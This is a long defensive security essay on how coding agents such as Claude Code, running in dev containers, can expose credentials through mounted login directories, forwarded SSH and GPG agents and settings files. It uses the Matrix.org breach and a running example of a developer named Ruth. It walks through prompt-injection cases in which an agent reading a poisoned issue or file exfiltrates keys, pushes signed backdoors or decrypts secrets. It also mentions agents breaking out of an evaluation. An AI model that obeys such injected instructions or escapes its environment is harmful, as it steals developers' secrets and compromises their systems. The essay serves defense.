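Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of a related problem, in which Claude Code ran code from a repository before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, the repository's settings file contained a hook that Claude Code ran at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user has answered.

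That fix probably wouldn't help with a mounted `~/.claude`. Claude Code treats the settings there as the user's own, so they shouldn't trigger a prompt. If the developer also mounts `.claude.json`, the container may be able to change the record of which projects the user trusts.

A weaker version of the problem remains when no login directory is mounted, because the project directory is a writable bind mount in most setups. An injected command can edit the project's settings or build scripts, and the changes appear on the host at once. If a developer has already trusted the folder and later runs Claude Code or a build there outside the container, the attacker's code may run on the host. Reviewing the changes first helps if the review includes hidden and Git-ignored files.

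### Anthropic's test with an AWS credentials file

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude Code sent out `~/.aws/credentials` in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had received the prompt in an email that looked like an ordinary request for help.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably one well-made request worked, not a general success rate. The instruction came through the user, so the result also isn't evidence about poisoned web pages or issues. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

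Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts commands on the host but lets them read files by default, and relies on blocking network access. A container's main advantage over this sandbox is that it hides host files unless they are mounted, and a developer who mounts `~/.aws` gives up that advantage.

Blocking outgoing connections is a useful second defense, but an attacker may still be able to steal data through a permitted destination. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, which runs in a virtual machine with a network filter that had to allow Anthropic's own service. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic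 now also checks that such requests use the session's own token. A container that can reach GitHub has the same weakness if its filter checks only the address.

### Secrets in Claude Code's settings files

Credentials can also enter a container by accident, through the project directory. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" when Claude Code asks permission to run a command, Claude Code saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. If the rule records the exact command and the command included a password, the file contains the password.

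In early November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 public copies of the file on GitHub, of which 1,122, or about 1%, contained at least one real secret. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* gives the most detailed breakdown. Those 1,122 files contained 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins for public servers, 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab or the package registry npm, and 23 AWS keys. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, though one organization confirmed that its key had been live.

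A larger figure, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, also includes those found in older versions of the file, settings files that teams share on purpose and saved chat transcripts. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* wrongly presents this as the total for the settings files alone. It also reports that Claude co-authored the commit in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, so the coding agent helped publish the secret in nearly half of them.

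The security firm Lakera had found the same problem in npm packages in April. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), 428 of about 46,500 packages included the settings file, and 33 of those files, or one in 13, had live credentials. That share is much higher than Apiiro's, but the two firms searched different places and may have counted differently.

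Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the program sets Git to ignore the file when it creates it, so users must have created and committed the exposed copies themselves. But GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* notes that Claude Code adds the exclusion to the developer's personal Git configuration and not to the project, so it doesn't apply on any other machine.

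Containers probably widen this gap. If Claude Code runs only in the container, the exclusion goes into the container's home directory, while the settings file goes into the project directory shared with the host. The exclusion then doesn't apply when a developer commits from the host. GitLab recommends adding the file to the project's own `.gitignore`, which works in both places. Scanning for secrets is less reliable, since two common scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, together missed 215 of Apiiro's 1,122 files.

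A file excluded from Git is still in the mounted project directory as plain text, where an injected command in the container can read it and malware on the host can find it. A developer who has avoided mounting `~/.aws` may still have an AWS key in the project folder because of a command they approved months earlier.

### What Ruth's mounts expose

Ruth's laptop runs Linux without a credential store, so her GitHub token is in a plaintext file. She mounts `~/.claude`, `~/.config/gh` and `~/.aws` into the container as writable, and everything there works as it does in her terminal.

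The injected command copies all three directories. With the GitHub token, the attacker can write to all 40 repositories until Ruth revokes it. The AWS keys give the attacker whatever access she has in AWS. Her Claude login lets the attacker use her subscription and perhaps the services connected to it.

Her SSH key isn't in any of these directories, so the attacker can't reach the three internal servers at first. But the attacker can add a command to her Claude Code settings and wait for her to start it on the laptop, where that command can use her SSH key. Mounting `~/.claude` as read-only would block this route, but the attacker could still steal the tokens.

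If Ruth instead gives Claude Code a volume for this one project and mounts none of the three directories, the attacker gets her Claude login and the project's files and session history. Claude Code then can't push to GitHub until she gives it another login, such as a token for the project's repository alone.

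## SSH agent forwarding and the 2019 Matrix.org breach

A developer can let a coding agent push code without mounting any login directories by giving the container access to the host's SSH agent. The private keys stay on the host, which looks much safer than handing over a file of tokens, but an attacker who can reach the SSH agent can use the keys without copying them. In 2019, an attacker used the SSH agents of two staff members this way to take over much of the network behind Matrix.org, a public chat server.

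### How an SSH agent signs a login

SSH (Secure Shell) is a protocol for logging in to another machine and running commands there. Git can also use it to fetch and push. The server keeps a list of the public keys it accepts for each account, and the user logs in by signing some data with the matching private key. With an SSH agent, a login goes as follows.

1. The client (usually the program `ssh`) connects to the server, and the two sides agree on encryption keys. Both contribute fresh random values. The exchange also produces a session identifier, which, according to Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *SSH Authentication Protocol*, "uniquely identifies this session".
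2. The client asks the SSH agent, through its socket, which public keys it has.
3. The client offers one of these to the server, which checks whether the key is on the account's list.
4. The client puts together the data to be signed, including the session identifier, the account name and the public key, and sends it through the socket.
5. The SSH agent signs the data with the private key and returns the signature.
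6. The client passes the signature to the server, which checks it against the public key and opens the session.

The private key never passes through the socket. *SSH agent restriction* (Miller, 2022) describes a deliberately simple protocol whose operations include adding and deleting keys, listing public keys and making signatures. Damien Miller, a developer of OpenSSH, the standard SSH software on Linux and Macs, has since written the protocol up as a draft internet standard, *SSH Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026).

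The server would also reject a stolen signature at a later login, because the new session has a different identifier. An attacker who can use the socket has no reason to steal signatures, because they can open a new session, request a new signature, and repeat this with every server that accepts one of the keys. Like a credential helper, the SSH agent can't distinguish the developer's push from an injected command. Once a session is open, it no longer depends on the agent.

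When a user logs in to a server with SSH agent forwarding on, the server gets a socket that connects back to the SSH agent on the user's own computer. The user can then log in from that server to a third machine without copying a key. *The Problem with SSH Agent Forwarding* (2019) quotes the OpenSSH manual's warning that anyone who can bypass file permissions on the server can use the socket too.

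### How the attacker got into Matrix.org

Matrix is an open chat protocol, and Matrix.org is its oldest and largest server. The project's developers run it as a free public service. In 2019 it ran on roughly 30 machines. The developers had set up most of these in a hurry two years earlier, with default settings that allowed SSH agent forwarding and direct logins as root, the unrestricted administrator account.

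On 13 March 2019 an attacker broke into Jenkins, the program that built and tested Matrix.org's software. The team had put Jenkins on the public internet so that outside contributors could see the test results, and had missed a security notice about it. From Jenkins the attacker got into an old Mac Pro that ran tests for the mobile apps, and installed a program that waited for someone to log in with a forwarded SSH agent. The program would then use the agent to add the attacker's public key to the root account of as many other machines as possible.

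Three weeks later, at 12:32 GMT on 4 April, a team member logged in to the Mac for maintenance and forwarded an SSH agent to make it easier to reach other machines. The attacker used the forwarded agent to get into other hosts, and the team eventually found the attacker's key on 19 hosts. On 5 April the attacker did the same with another developer's agent when that developer logged in to a production server, and got into two more hosts.

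Several team members had configured SSH to forward their agents to every matrix.org machine. They knew the usual advice to forward only to trusted servers, and they trusted their own. The advice fails in this case because a server's owner may not know that an attacker is already on it.

The team discovered the breach by chance after an outside security researcher told them on 9 April that their Jenkins was out of date. While checking it the next day, they found an unfamiliar key in an obsolete file that the SSH server still read. They removed the attacker's access by 11 April, then rebuilt the whole network.

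### What the attacker took and what the team changed

The attacker had access to the production database, which held unencrypted messages, password hashes and access tokens. According to *We have discovered and addressed a security breach* (2019), the team's first public notice, the attacker copied the password hashes. The team revoked every access token, which logged out all users. Users without a backup of their encryption keys lost access to their old encrypted messages.

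The attacker had also gained access to the team's package signing keys. The team found no tampered packages but had to revoke the keys. Google offered no way to replace a compromised signing key, so the team had to publish the Android app as a new app and lost all its ratings, reviews and download counts.

On 12 April, after the rebuild, the attacker redirected the matrix.org web address to their own page. They used a stolen key for Cloudflare, the company that managed the address, so they no longer needed access to any of the project's machines. The team thought they had replaced that key, but Cloudflare's account screen had led them to replace a personal one instead.

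The attacker then posted a series of GitHub issues about the team's mistakes, and argued in one that banning SSH agent forwarding would have prevented a complete takeover. The team largely agreed and advised never using it. The attacker's claim is plausible but hard to prove, because most accounts on most servers also had a copy of the project's configuration files, which contained unencrypted passwords and keys. An attacker might have used those to gain extensive access without agent forwarding.

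The team turned off agent forwarding on all their servers. To reach one machine through another, they switched to SSH's `-J` option, which only passes the encrypted connection through the intermediate machine, so the login happens on the user's own computer. They stopped exposing SSH to the internet, split the network into separate zones, and began requiring a second factor for SSH logins. They also limited what each SSH key could open and stopped users from adding accepted keys to their own accounts, which would have made the attacker's trap much less effective.

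### Lateral movement needs a credential and a route

To move from one machine to another, an attacker needs a network connection to the next machine and either a credential it accepts or a software bug that lets them in without one. The Matrix.org attacker had a connection at each step, and used a bug to get into the Jenkins server and credentials for the other steps.

| Step | What gave access | Network route |
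|---|---|---|
| Into Jenkins | A known software bug | Jenkins's public web address |
| From the Mac to the other machines | A team member's SSH agent | SSH connections between the project's machines |
| Back into those machines on later days | The attacker's own SSH key | SSH open to the internet |
| Redirecting the web address | The Cloudflare key | Cloudflare's public service |

Removing either the credential or the route would have stopped a step of the attack. The team's company also ran newer servers for paying customers, which were managed separately and didn't allow root logins over SSH. The team found no evidence that the attacker got into those servers.

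The attacker used the first SSH agent only to add a key, which then let them log in without the agent. Even if the team member had disconnected from the Mac a minute later, the attacker would still have had access for the following week. After an attack, a developer therefore has to close the socket and also find out what the attacker did while it was open.

As with the Mac, an attacker may be able to run commands in a coding agent's container, and a developer connects an SSH agent to it. The container is in one respect an easier target, because its SSH agent socket typically stays open for the whole working session, so an attacker who injects a command doesn't have to wait for anyone to log in. AI agents can also move between systems themselves, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke out of an evaluation and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

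### Which servers a container can reach

A container can often reach a company's internal servers by default. Docker normally makes a container's outbound connections appear to come from the developer's computer. If that computer is on the company network, directly or through a VPN, a server that accepts connections only from company machines will usually accept the container's connections too.

Some setups go further and let the container or sandbox share the host's network. *Leave network egress open; egress filtering is out of scope* (2026), a design record for a tool that keeps Claude Code away from a developer's credentials, acknowledges that a session in such a setup can reach internal services and read the host's network settings. The project accepted this in May 2026, reasoning that the surrounding container should handle filtering. Within six weeks it reversed the decision and restricted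 Claude Code's outgoing connections by default.

Trail of Bits, a security company, publishes a container that combines a forwarded SSH agent with an open network. According to the company's *Claude Code in a devcontainer*, the container runs Claude Code without permission prompts, and its purposes include auditing clients' code and exploring untrusted repositories. The company says that the container isolates the filesystem but is not a complete sandbox, and that it has full outbound network access by default.

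That version of the documentation didn't mention the SSH agent. In *Add threat model section to README*, the contributor DarkaMaul later added that the host's SSH agent socket is forwarded automatically and lets code in the container "authenticate as you". The automatic forwarding may not apply to Trail of Bits' own commands, which use the Dev Containers command-line tool rather than VS Code.

With both in place, an injected command can reach and authenticate to every server that accepts the developer's key and is reachable from the laptop. That is a poor default for a container used to read untrusted code. A developer who only wants to audit a repository doesn't need to push, and can unload the keys before opening it.

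Trail of Bits also suggests firewall rules that allow connections only to Anthropic, GitHub and a few package registries. Commands in the container could then no longer use the SSH agent to log in to internal servers, though they could still use it with GitHub. But the developer sets the rules from inside the container, where the ordinary user can act as administrator without a password. An injected command runs as that user, so it could presumably remove the rules.

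### Anthropic's firewall script

Anthropic's example container runs a script at startup that sets up a firewall. Anthropic recommends restricting the network in this way when a developer turns off permission prompts, and says that the script limits outgoing traffic to the destinations it allows. But 2025 and 2026 copies of the script, both titled *init firewall*, allow outgoing connections to any address on port 22, the standard port for SSH.

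Anthropic's earlier documentation disclosed that the firewall permits outbound SSH, and the company now calls the container a working example, not a maintained product. But the container can still reach internal servers that accept SSH on port 22, which a developer could easily overlook because the firewall has a short list of allowed sites. The rule also lets an attacker send data to their own server on port 22 without using the developer's keys.

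A second rule allows all traffic to and from what the script calls the host network. The script defines this as the 256 addresses that share their first three numbers with the container's gateway, through which its traffic leaves. In an ordinary Docker setup, the gateway belongs to Docker's private network, so the rule covers the host and perhaps neighboring containers, but not the office network. The container can still contact any service on the host that listens at the gateway address, such as a development database. If the container shares the host's network, the gateway is probably the office or home router, and the rule opens every port on the machines in that range.

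The script ends by checking that the container can't load example.com and can reach GitHub. Both checks pass whether or not the container can connect to other hosts over SSH.

Developers who use only GitHub can probably delete the port 22 rule without losing anything, because the script separately allows GitHub's published address ranges, including those for Git, on every port. Someone with a company GitLab server would have to add its address. Even then, the firewall can only allow or block whole servers. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* notes that the firewall works on network addresses, and that all of a developer's GitHub repositories share the same ones.

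### McCanna's case for the socket

Some security practitioners recommend an SSH agent for this purpose. In *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets*, Patrick McCanna argues that developers should never let a coding agent read a private key. He considers a socket the better choice because it provides a capability, something the coding agent can do through a controlled channel, instead of a secret. In his account, the capability works only while the SSH agent runs, only through SSH, and only for signing. The developer can end it with one command, without replacing any keys.

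A copied key is worse, because the developer has to remove it from every server that accepts it and may not notice the theft for months.

The time limit offers only partial protection, though. Stopping the SSH agent prevents new signatures but doesn't close open sessions, and the Matrix.org attacker needed the socket only long enough to add a key. On an ordinary Linux server, users can normally add accepted keys to their own accounts, so an attacker who logs in once can add a key and log in again without the agent. GitHub limits SSH users to Git operations and gives them no command line, so an attacker can't add a key to the account that way. They can still push code, which stays there after the socket closes and may run on other people's machines.

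Miller points out that an attacker who controls a machine with a forwarded SSH agent can use general-purpose networking tools to let other hosts use that SSH agent. The attacker's own computer can then log in to GitHub as the developer, with the container relaying each request for a signature. The login would come from an unfamiliar address, but the signature would be valid. McCanna's further claim that the coding agent can't use the key from another machine is therefore true of the key itself but not of the access it gives. An attacker can log in to a server on the public internet this way even if the container has no route to that server, as long as the container can reach the attacker.

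Limiting the socket to SSH and signing doesn't restrict much. Through SSH, a user can run any command that their account allows on the server. Every login with an SSH key requires a signature, and developers increasingly use SSH keys to sign commits as well. Limiting which servers and repositories the key can open would help, but the socket doesn't set those limits.

McCanna acknowledges part of this, warning that any process running under the developer's account can request signatures. For cautious readers, he suggests a separate SSH agent for the sandbox with limited keys, such as read-only deploy keys, or short-lived certificates. This is much better than his main example, in which the developer loads a personal key and the coding agent gets what he calls full SSH access. With a separate SSH agent, the forwarded socket gives no access to the developer's usual keys. Starting one takes a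 single command, so it is the easiest improvement for anyone who already forwards a socket.

### Limiting a key to certain servers

OpenSSH 8.9, released in 2022, lets a developer restrict where a key works by naming the permitted servers with `ssh-add -h` when loading it. These destination constraints were meant to stop malicious servers from using a forwarded SSH agent to log in wherever the agent's keys might work (Edge, 2022). Keys are unconstrained by default, according to OpenBSD's *ssh-add.1* manual, so few developers are likely to have constraints they didn't set deliberately.

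The SSH agent cannot directly detect where a connection goes, so it requires proof of the destination. For example, a developer might load a key with `github.com` as the only permitted server.

1. `ssh-add` looks up GitHub's host keys, the public keys that identify its servers, in a local file of known servers. It gives them to the SSH agent along with the developer's key.
2. When `ssh` later connects to a server, the server signs the session identifier with its own host key. `ssh` passes the identifier, the host key and this signature to the SSH agent.
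3. The SSH agent checks the signature and records which server the session belongs to. According to OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent*, it refuses a session identifier that it has already recorded on the same connection.
4. `ssh` asks for the login signature. The SSH agent reads the session identifier and account name in the data, confirms that the session is the one it recorded, and signs only if the key's constraints permit that server and account.

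The restriction to `github.com` should hold even if an attacker controls everything in the container, although OpenSSH designed it for agents forwarded over SSH connections rather than sockets mounted into containers. The attacker can replace `ssh` with a program that gives the agent false information. But to use the key on an internal server, that program would have to present GitHub's signature on the internal server's session identifier, and GitHub only signs identifiers for its own sessions. Miller likewise says that an attacker can't forge the final destination.

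OpenSSH also lets a developer allow a key on the local computer but not through a forwarded SSH agent, but this restriction doesn't work with a mounted socket. The SSH agent relies on `ssh` to report that it is forwarding a connection. A mounted socket involves no such report, so a request from the container looks the same to the SSH agent as one from the developer's own terminal. Miller describes this limitation for forwarding tools that don't take part in the scheme. A developer who wants a key to work for an internal server from the host but not from the container therefore needs a second SSH agent.

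A longer list of permitted servers gives an attacker more host keys to try to steal. An attacker with root access to a permitted server can copy its host key and use it to sign session identifiers for other servers. Through a mounted socket, they could then probably log in to servers that aren't on the list, because the SSH agent doesn't require the login data it signs to include the server's host key when a connection appears to be local. The agent leaves out this requirement to support older servers. If the list contains only `github.com`, the attacker would first have to steal GitHub's host key.

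Constraints also can't limit a key to one repository. They can restrict its use to a particular account on a server, but everyone who uses GitHub over SSH logs in to the same account, `git`, and GitHub identifies the user by the key. The client specifies the repository only after login, in the command it asks GitHub to run, so the data the SSH agent signs during login doesn't include it. A developer who wants that limit needs a different key, such as a deploy key, which GitHub accepts for a single repository.

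Constrained keys have some practical drawbacks. They can't sign Git commits, because the SSH agent refuses to sign anything it can't recognize as a login to a permitted server, though for a container this is arguably an advantage. The developer must also have the server's host keys on file before loading the key. An SSH agent that doesn't support constraints refuses to load the key at all, which is inconvenient but safer than ignoring the constraints. Instead of constraining a key, OpenSSH can ask for approval of each use, though the prompt has its own weaknesses.

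### A risk to the host itself

A socket can also expose the host to bugs in the SSH agent. In July 2023 the security company Qualys showed that an attacker with access to a forwarded SSH agent could make it load unrelated software libraries from the user's computer, and could combine their side effects to run code there. OpenSSH fixed this vulnerability, CVE-2023-38408, in version 9.3p2.

The same release made the SSH agent refuse requests from remote machines to load these libraries. That protection again relies on `ssh` to mark a request as remote, so it probably doesn't cover a mounted socket. The known attack no longer works on an updated host, but an attacker with access to the socket could still exploit an unpatched bug.

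### What Ruth's SSH agent exposes

Ruth has learned not to mount login directories, and she has removed her GitHub login from the host's credential helper and from VS Code. She uses SSH instead. Her only key is in the SSH agent, which VS Code forwards to the container, and her laptop is connected to the company VPN.

The injected command uses the socket to log in to GitHub and can read and change all 40 repositories. It can't add collaborators or webhooks, which a GitHub CLI token would allow, because Ruth's key works only for Git operations. It then logs in to the three internal servers, which accept the same key, and adds the attacker's key to her account on each.

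When Ruth closes the container in the evening, the SSH agent stops signing for it. The attacker's key is still on the servers, but the attacker can no longer reach them because they aren't on the internet. A careful attacker would have prepared for this by installing a program that connects outward from one of the servers. Ruth has to check the servers for added keys and unfamiliar programs, and the repositories for changes she didn't make, because replacing her own key wouldn't remove any of these.

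Each precaution changes what the injected command can reach in the first place.

| Ruth's setup | GitHub repositories | Internal servers |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarded SSH agent, open network | 40 | 3 |
| The same, with Anthropic's firewall script | 40 | 3, over SSH |
| The same script without its port 22 rule | 40 | None, in an ordinary Docker setup |
| Open network, with her key limited to `github.com` | 40 | None |
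| Open network, with a separate SSH agent that holds only a deploy key for the project | 1 | None that accept the key |

Limiting Ruth's key to `github.com` would also stop her from logging in to the three servers from her own terminal, unless she loads a second key for them into an SSH agent that she doesn't forward. The separate SSH agent doesn't affect her normal logins. She can't use it to fetch the other 39 repositories from inside the container, but the task never required them.

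## GPG agent forwarding and signed commits

A deploy key lets a coding agent push to one repository, but some projects also require signed commits, so developers give the container access to a signing key. By default, Git makes these signatures with `gpg`, the command-line program of the GnuPG encryption software. Developers often use the same GPG key to sign software releases and decrypt files, so forwarding the GPG agent lets the container do those things too.

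### What a GPG agent does

Like an SSH agent, a GPG agent signs data on request without giving out the private key. It also decrypts data encrypted with the matching public key. According to GnuPG's *Invoking GPG-AGENT*, `gpg` starts the agent automatically when it needs one, so a developer may have one running without having set it up.

A passphrase normally protects each key. When the GPG agent needs the passphrase, a helper program called Pinentry shows a dialog on the host, and the GPG agent then caches the passphrase for ten minutes. Each use restarts the ten minutes, up to a limit of two hours. An injected command that keeps using the key can therefore have access for two hours after the user enters the passphrase once.

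GnuPG caches passphrases separately for the socket it provides for forwarding, so unlocking a key on the host doesn't unlock it for the container. The developer has to enter the passphrase again for the container's first signature. If the coding agent routinely signs its commits, the developer will do this regularly, and an injected command can wait until the developer has entered the passphrase.

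The `ignore-cache-for-signing` option makes the GPG agent ask for the passphrase before every signature. This gives the developer a chance to notice an unexpected request, but the dialog can't show which commit is being signed because `gpg` sends the agent only a hash of the data. The option has no effect on decryption.

### The restricted socket

Programs on the host use the GPG agent's main socket, which accepts all of the agent's commands. GnuPG also creates an "extra" socket, which accepts only a few commands and is meant for forwarding to other machines. Werner Koch, GnuPG's main author, listed those commands in *Commands supported by extra socket* (2019).

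| Request | Through the extra socket | What an injected command could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign data | Allowed | Sign commits, releases or messages as the developer |
| Decrypt data | Allowed | Read files encrypted to the developer |
| Set the text of the passphrase dialog | Allowed | Give a false reason for a request |
| List all keys | Refused | Find out which keys the developer has |
| Export or delete a key | Refused | Copy the key or destroy it |
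| Ask for any passphrase and return it | Refused | Show a password dialog on the host and read the answer |

Since 2022, GnuPG has slightly relaxed one of these restrictions by letting developers mark individual keys as visible through the extra socket, according to Koch (2024) in *Agent forwarding issue*.

In *symmetric passphrase with remote (extra, restricted) gpg-agent*, Wrochna (2024) describes a side effect of the last refusal. He could sign over a forwarded extra socket, with the PIN dialog appearing on his own desktop, but he couldn't encrypt a file with a password because GnuPG returned a "Forbidden" error when it tried to get the passphrase. The same refusal stops an injected command from opening a genuine GnuPG dialog on the host to ask for, say, the developer's login password.

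A developer who forwards the main socket instead, perhaps to avoid repeated passphrase prompts, loses these protections. Mackintosh (2025) warned in *Agent socket security model documentation* that on some systems an attacker can run code through the main socket but not through the extra one. He found no documentation of how much trust each socket requires.

### What VS Code forwards

VS Code forwards the GPG agent's extra socket. In a log quoted in *Chaining Remote-SSH + Dev Container breaks git credentials forwarding* (jellllly420, 2025), the container's ordinary GPG socket connects to `S.gpg-agent.extra` on the host.

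The same report shows that a developer can be wrong about which machine's keys a container gets. jellllly420 connected from a Mac to an Ubuntu laptop, and then to a container on the laptop. The container's SSH socket led to the Mac, but its GPG socket led to the laptop. A maintainer explained that the extension uses the keys on the intermediate machine, here the laptop, if it finds the right software there.

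Some container images already include GnuPG, so a developer who also has it on the host may share a GPG key by accident. In *Prevent GPG key sharing in VSCode remote container*, Karl found no VS Code setting to prevent this, at least in an older version. VS Code had also copied his public keyring, a file of public keys, into the container. An injected command can read that file to find out which keys the developer probably has, even though it can't list them through the extra socket.

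Emptying `GPG_AGENT_INFO`, as Demmel does in *Coding agents in secured VS Code dev containers*, doesn't stop `gpg` from finding the GPG agent. GnuPG has ignored that variable since version 2.1, according to Koch (2018) in *Forward gpg-agent to container*. `gpg` now looks for the agent's socket in a standard location, but Demmel's cleanup script deletes sockets only under `/tmp`. Leaving GnuPG out of the container should work better. Setting `extra-socket` to `none` on the host also stops the GPG agent from creating the socket that VS Code forwards.

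New installations of GnuPG since version 2.4.1 store public keys in a way that VS Code can't read. VS Code's workaround is to export all private keys to a file and import them again, but it doesn't include a step to delete the file. If the developer runs the commands in the project directory, the container gets a copy of the keys, protected only by their passphrases.

### How an injected command gets a commit signed

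Suppose a coding agent in such a container reads a poisoned issue and follows an instruction to add a backdoor.

1. The injected command changes a file and makes an ordinary Git commit. Git takes the developer's name, email address and choice of signing key from the `.gitconfig` that VS Code copied into the container.
2. Git writes a short record with the author, the committer, the message and a reference to the exact contents of the files. It passes this record to `gpg`.
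3. `gpg` calculates a hash of the record and sends it through the socket, along with the identifier of the developer's key.
4. The GPG agent on the host signs the hash. If it still has the passphrase in memory, the developer sees nothing.
5. `gpg` returns the signature to Git, which stores it in the commit.

If the developer has set Git to sign every commit, the copied settings include that preference, so the attacker doesn't have to request a signature.

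### What GitHub's "Verified" label means

Git lets users put any name on a commit, and GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* presents signatures as a remedy. According to *About commit signature verification*, GitHub labels a commit "Verified" if its signature matches a public key the user has added to their account.

The injected commit passes this test. The label is evidence that someone who could use the key signed exactly this content, but the key's owner may not have written the code, read it or known about it. GitHub's optional "vigilant mode" doesn't help, because it flags unsigned commits that carry the user's name, and this one has a valid signature.

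The label is also permanent. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024) announced that GitHub would verify a signature once, when the commit arrives, and keep the result. The attacker's commit therefore stays "Verified" in that repository and its forks even if the developer later revokes the key. GitHub records the time of each verification, which can help the developer find commits that arrived during the attack.

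### Required signatures and permission to push

Administrators can make a branch reject any commit without a verified signature, but the injected commit would satisfy that rule. The rule is more useful against an attacker who has stolen only a push login and can't sign with a registered key. Even that attacker may get past it, because GitHub itself signs commits that users make on its website and some that they make through its API.

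To push a signed commit to GitHub, the attacker also needs write access to the repository, for example through a forwarded SSH agent. Without it, the commit stays in the project directory, where the developer may push it along with the coding agent's legitimate work. The attacker could also copy the signed commit out of the container and push it later with credentials stolen elsewhere. Closing the GPG agent socket wouldn't prevent that, but removing the GPG key from the GitHub account before the push should stop GitHub from verifying the commit.

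### Decryption through the same socket

When `gpg` encrypts a file, it generates a random key for that file and encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. To decrypt the file in a container, `gpg` sends the encrypted file key through the socket to the GPG agent, which decrypts the key and returns it for `gpg` to use on the file. GnuPG designed the extra socket for decryption as well as signing, and Koch's list includes no mode that permits only signing.

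An injected command can therefore read any file encrypted to the developer that it can obtain, unless a passphrase prompt alerts the developer. Some teams keep encrypted passwords in the project's repository. The password manager `pass` stores each password in a separate GPG-encrypted file, and many of its users synchronize these files through a private Git repository. If the container has the developer's full Git login, an injected command could fetch that repository and decrypt all of it. The attacker could also bring in an encrypted file from elsewhere, such as an old backup.

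The developer can revert a malicious commit but can't undo the disclosure of a password. After an attack of this kind, the developer needs to replace every password the attacker might have decrypted, even though the private key never left the host.

### DevPod's opt-in and Cursor's mounted keys

GPG forwarding in DevPod is opt-in, and users can enable it for all workspaces or a single one. Enabling it for a single workspace is safer, since a container for reading unfamiliar code rarely needs to sign anything. DevPod also forwards the extra socket, judging by a log in *Cannot forward gpg-agent with devpod in a "docker-in-docker" container* (RishikesavanRamesh, 2025).

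In *Gpg agent forwarding is broken in dev containers*, mintuhouse reported that signing didn't work in a September 2025 version of Cursor. Staff replied that Cursor's extension didn't forward GPG credentials and suggested a much riskier workaround, which was to mount the directory of GPG keys and run a GPG agent inside the container.

Copying the private key into the container, instead of forwarding the agent, lets an attacker steal the key file. The passphrase still protects the file, but the developer has to enter it inside the container, where an injected command may be able to record it. An attacker with both the file and the passphrase can sign on any machine until the developer revokes the key, and can decrypt old files even after that.

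A writable mount of the GnuPG directory also gives an attacker in the container a way to reach the host, as with `~/.claude`. A settings file in that directory can specify which program the GPG agent runs to ask for a passphrase. An injected command could change that setting, and the GPG agent on the host might later run the attacker's program.

In *Devcontainer Extension does not Mount/Copy GPG Configuration*, Cursor users objected to mounting their GPG configuration in the container because the setup was hard to share with colleagues, not because it exposed their keys. Staff later announced that version 1.0.32 of the extension supported GPG agent forwarding. Forwarding may be on by default, since a user named Polarising reported in *DevContainers* that it was active on one machine even though they had never configured GPG. Staff said the `EnableGPGAgentForwarding` setting could turn it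 off. Forwarding still failed on Windows in a May 2026 version. In *GPG not mounted correctly into Cursor Devcontainer*, staff again recommended the mount and told the user to check that the secret keys were in the container.

### A separate signing key, or no signature until review

A developer can instead create a signing key just for the coding agent. If the key is stored in the container, an attacker could copy it but could not use it to decrypt the developer's files or sign releases. The developer could revoke it without replacing any other key, and its signatures would show which commits came from the container.

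If the developer registers the key on their own account, GitHub will still mark the coding agent's commits "Verified" in the developer's name. A GitHub App can commit under its own identity instead. GitHub verifies a bot's commits only if they carry no custom author information, so the bot can't get the "Verified" label for a commit in the developer's name.

Developers who sign with SSH keys need to take similar care. In *Win11 -> WSL2 -> devcontainer ssh-add not accessible anymore*, bjoernb (2025) could sign commits in a container through a forwarded SSH agent, so blocking the GPG socket wouldn't have prevented signing. GitHub registers SSH keys for signing and login separately, so a developer can leave the container's login key unregistered for signing.

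The more cautious choice is to leave the coding agent's commits unsigned until a person has reviewed them. Demmel already lets Claude Code commit locally without credentials to push, then reviews the changes and pushes them himself. A developer can add signing to that step by turning off automatic signing in the container and using `git rebase` on the host to re-create the commits, signed. On a branch that requires signatures, GitHub will reject commits that nobody has signed. This adds a little work to each batch, and it only helps if the developer reads the changes, since one command can sign fifty unread commits.

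### What Ruth's GPG agent exposes

Ruth has given her container a separate SSH agent with a deploy key that can push to the project. The main branch requires signed commits, so she installs GnuPG in the container, and VS Code forwards her GPG agent. The repository also contains a file of test-server passwords, encrypted to Ruth and her colleagues.

She enters her passphrase when the coding agent makes its first commit. A few minutes later, the coding agent reads the poisoned issue. The injected command commits a backdoor in her name, gets it signed without another prompt and pushes it to the main branch, where GitHub marks the commit "Verified". The command then decrypts the password file, probably also without a prompt.

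Ruth's GPG key never left the laptop, so she doesn't have to replace it, but she has to remove the backdoor and her team has to change the test-server passwords. If she had mounted `~/.gnupg` instead of forwarding the agent, she would also have to revoke the key. If she had kept GPG out of the container, the injected command could still have pushed to an unprotected branch, but the main branch would have rejected an unsigned commit, and the attacker couldn't have read the password file.

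## The 2025 Nx attack: coding agents used to find credentials

In August 2025, an attacker put malicious code in Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, and used it to run commands on the machines of well over a thousand developers and collect their logins. The attack became known as s1ngularity, after the name of the repositories it created. It used a package's install script rather than prompt injection, but an install script runs with the developer's rights, as an injected command does, and can use the same logins. The script also tried to make the victims' own coding agents search for more logins.

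### How the attacker poisoned the packages

Developers download Nx about six million times a week, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack. The team's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), gives the sequence of events.

1. On 21 August the team added an automated job on GitHub that checked the titles of pull requests. The job inserted each title into a shell command, so anyone who opened a pull request could run commands by writing them in the title.
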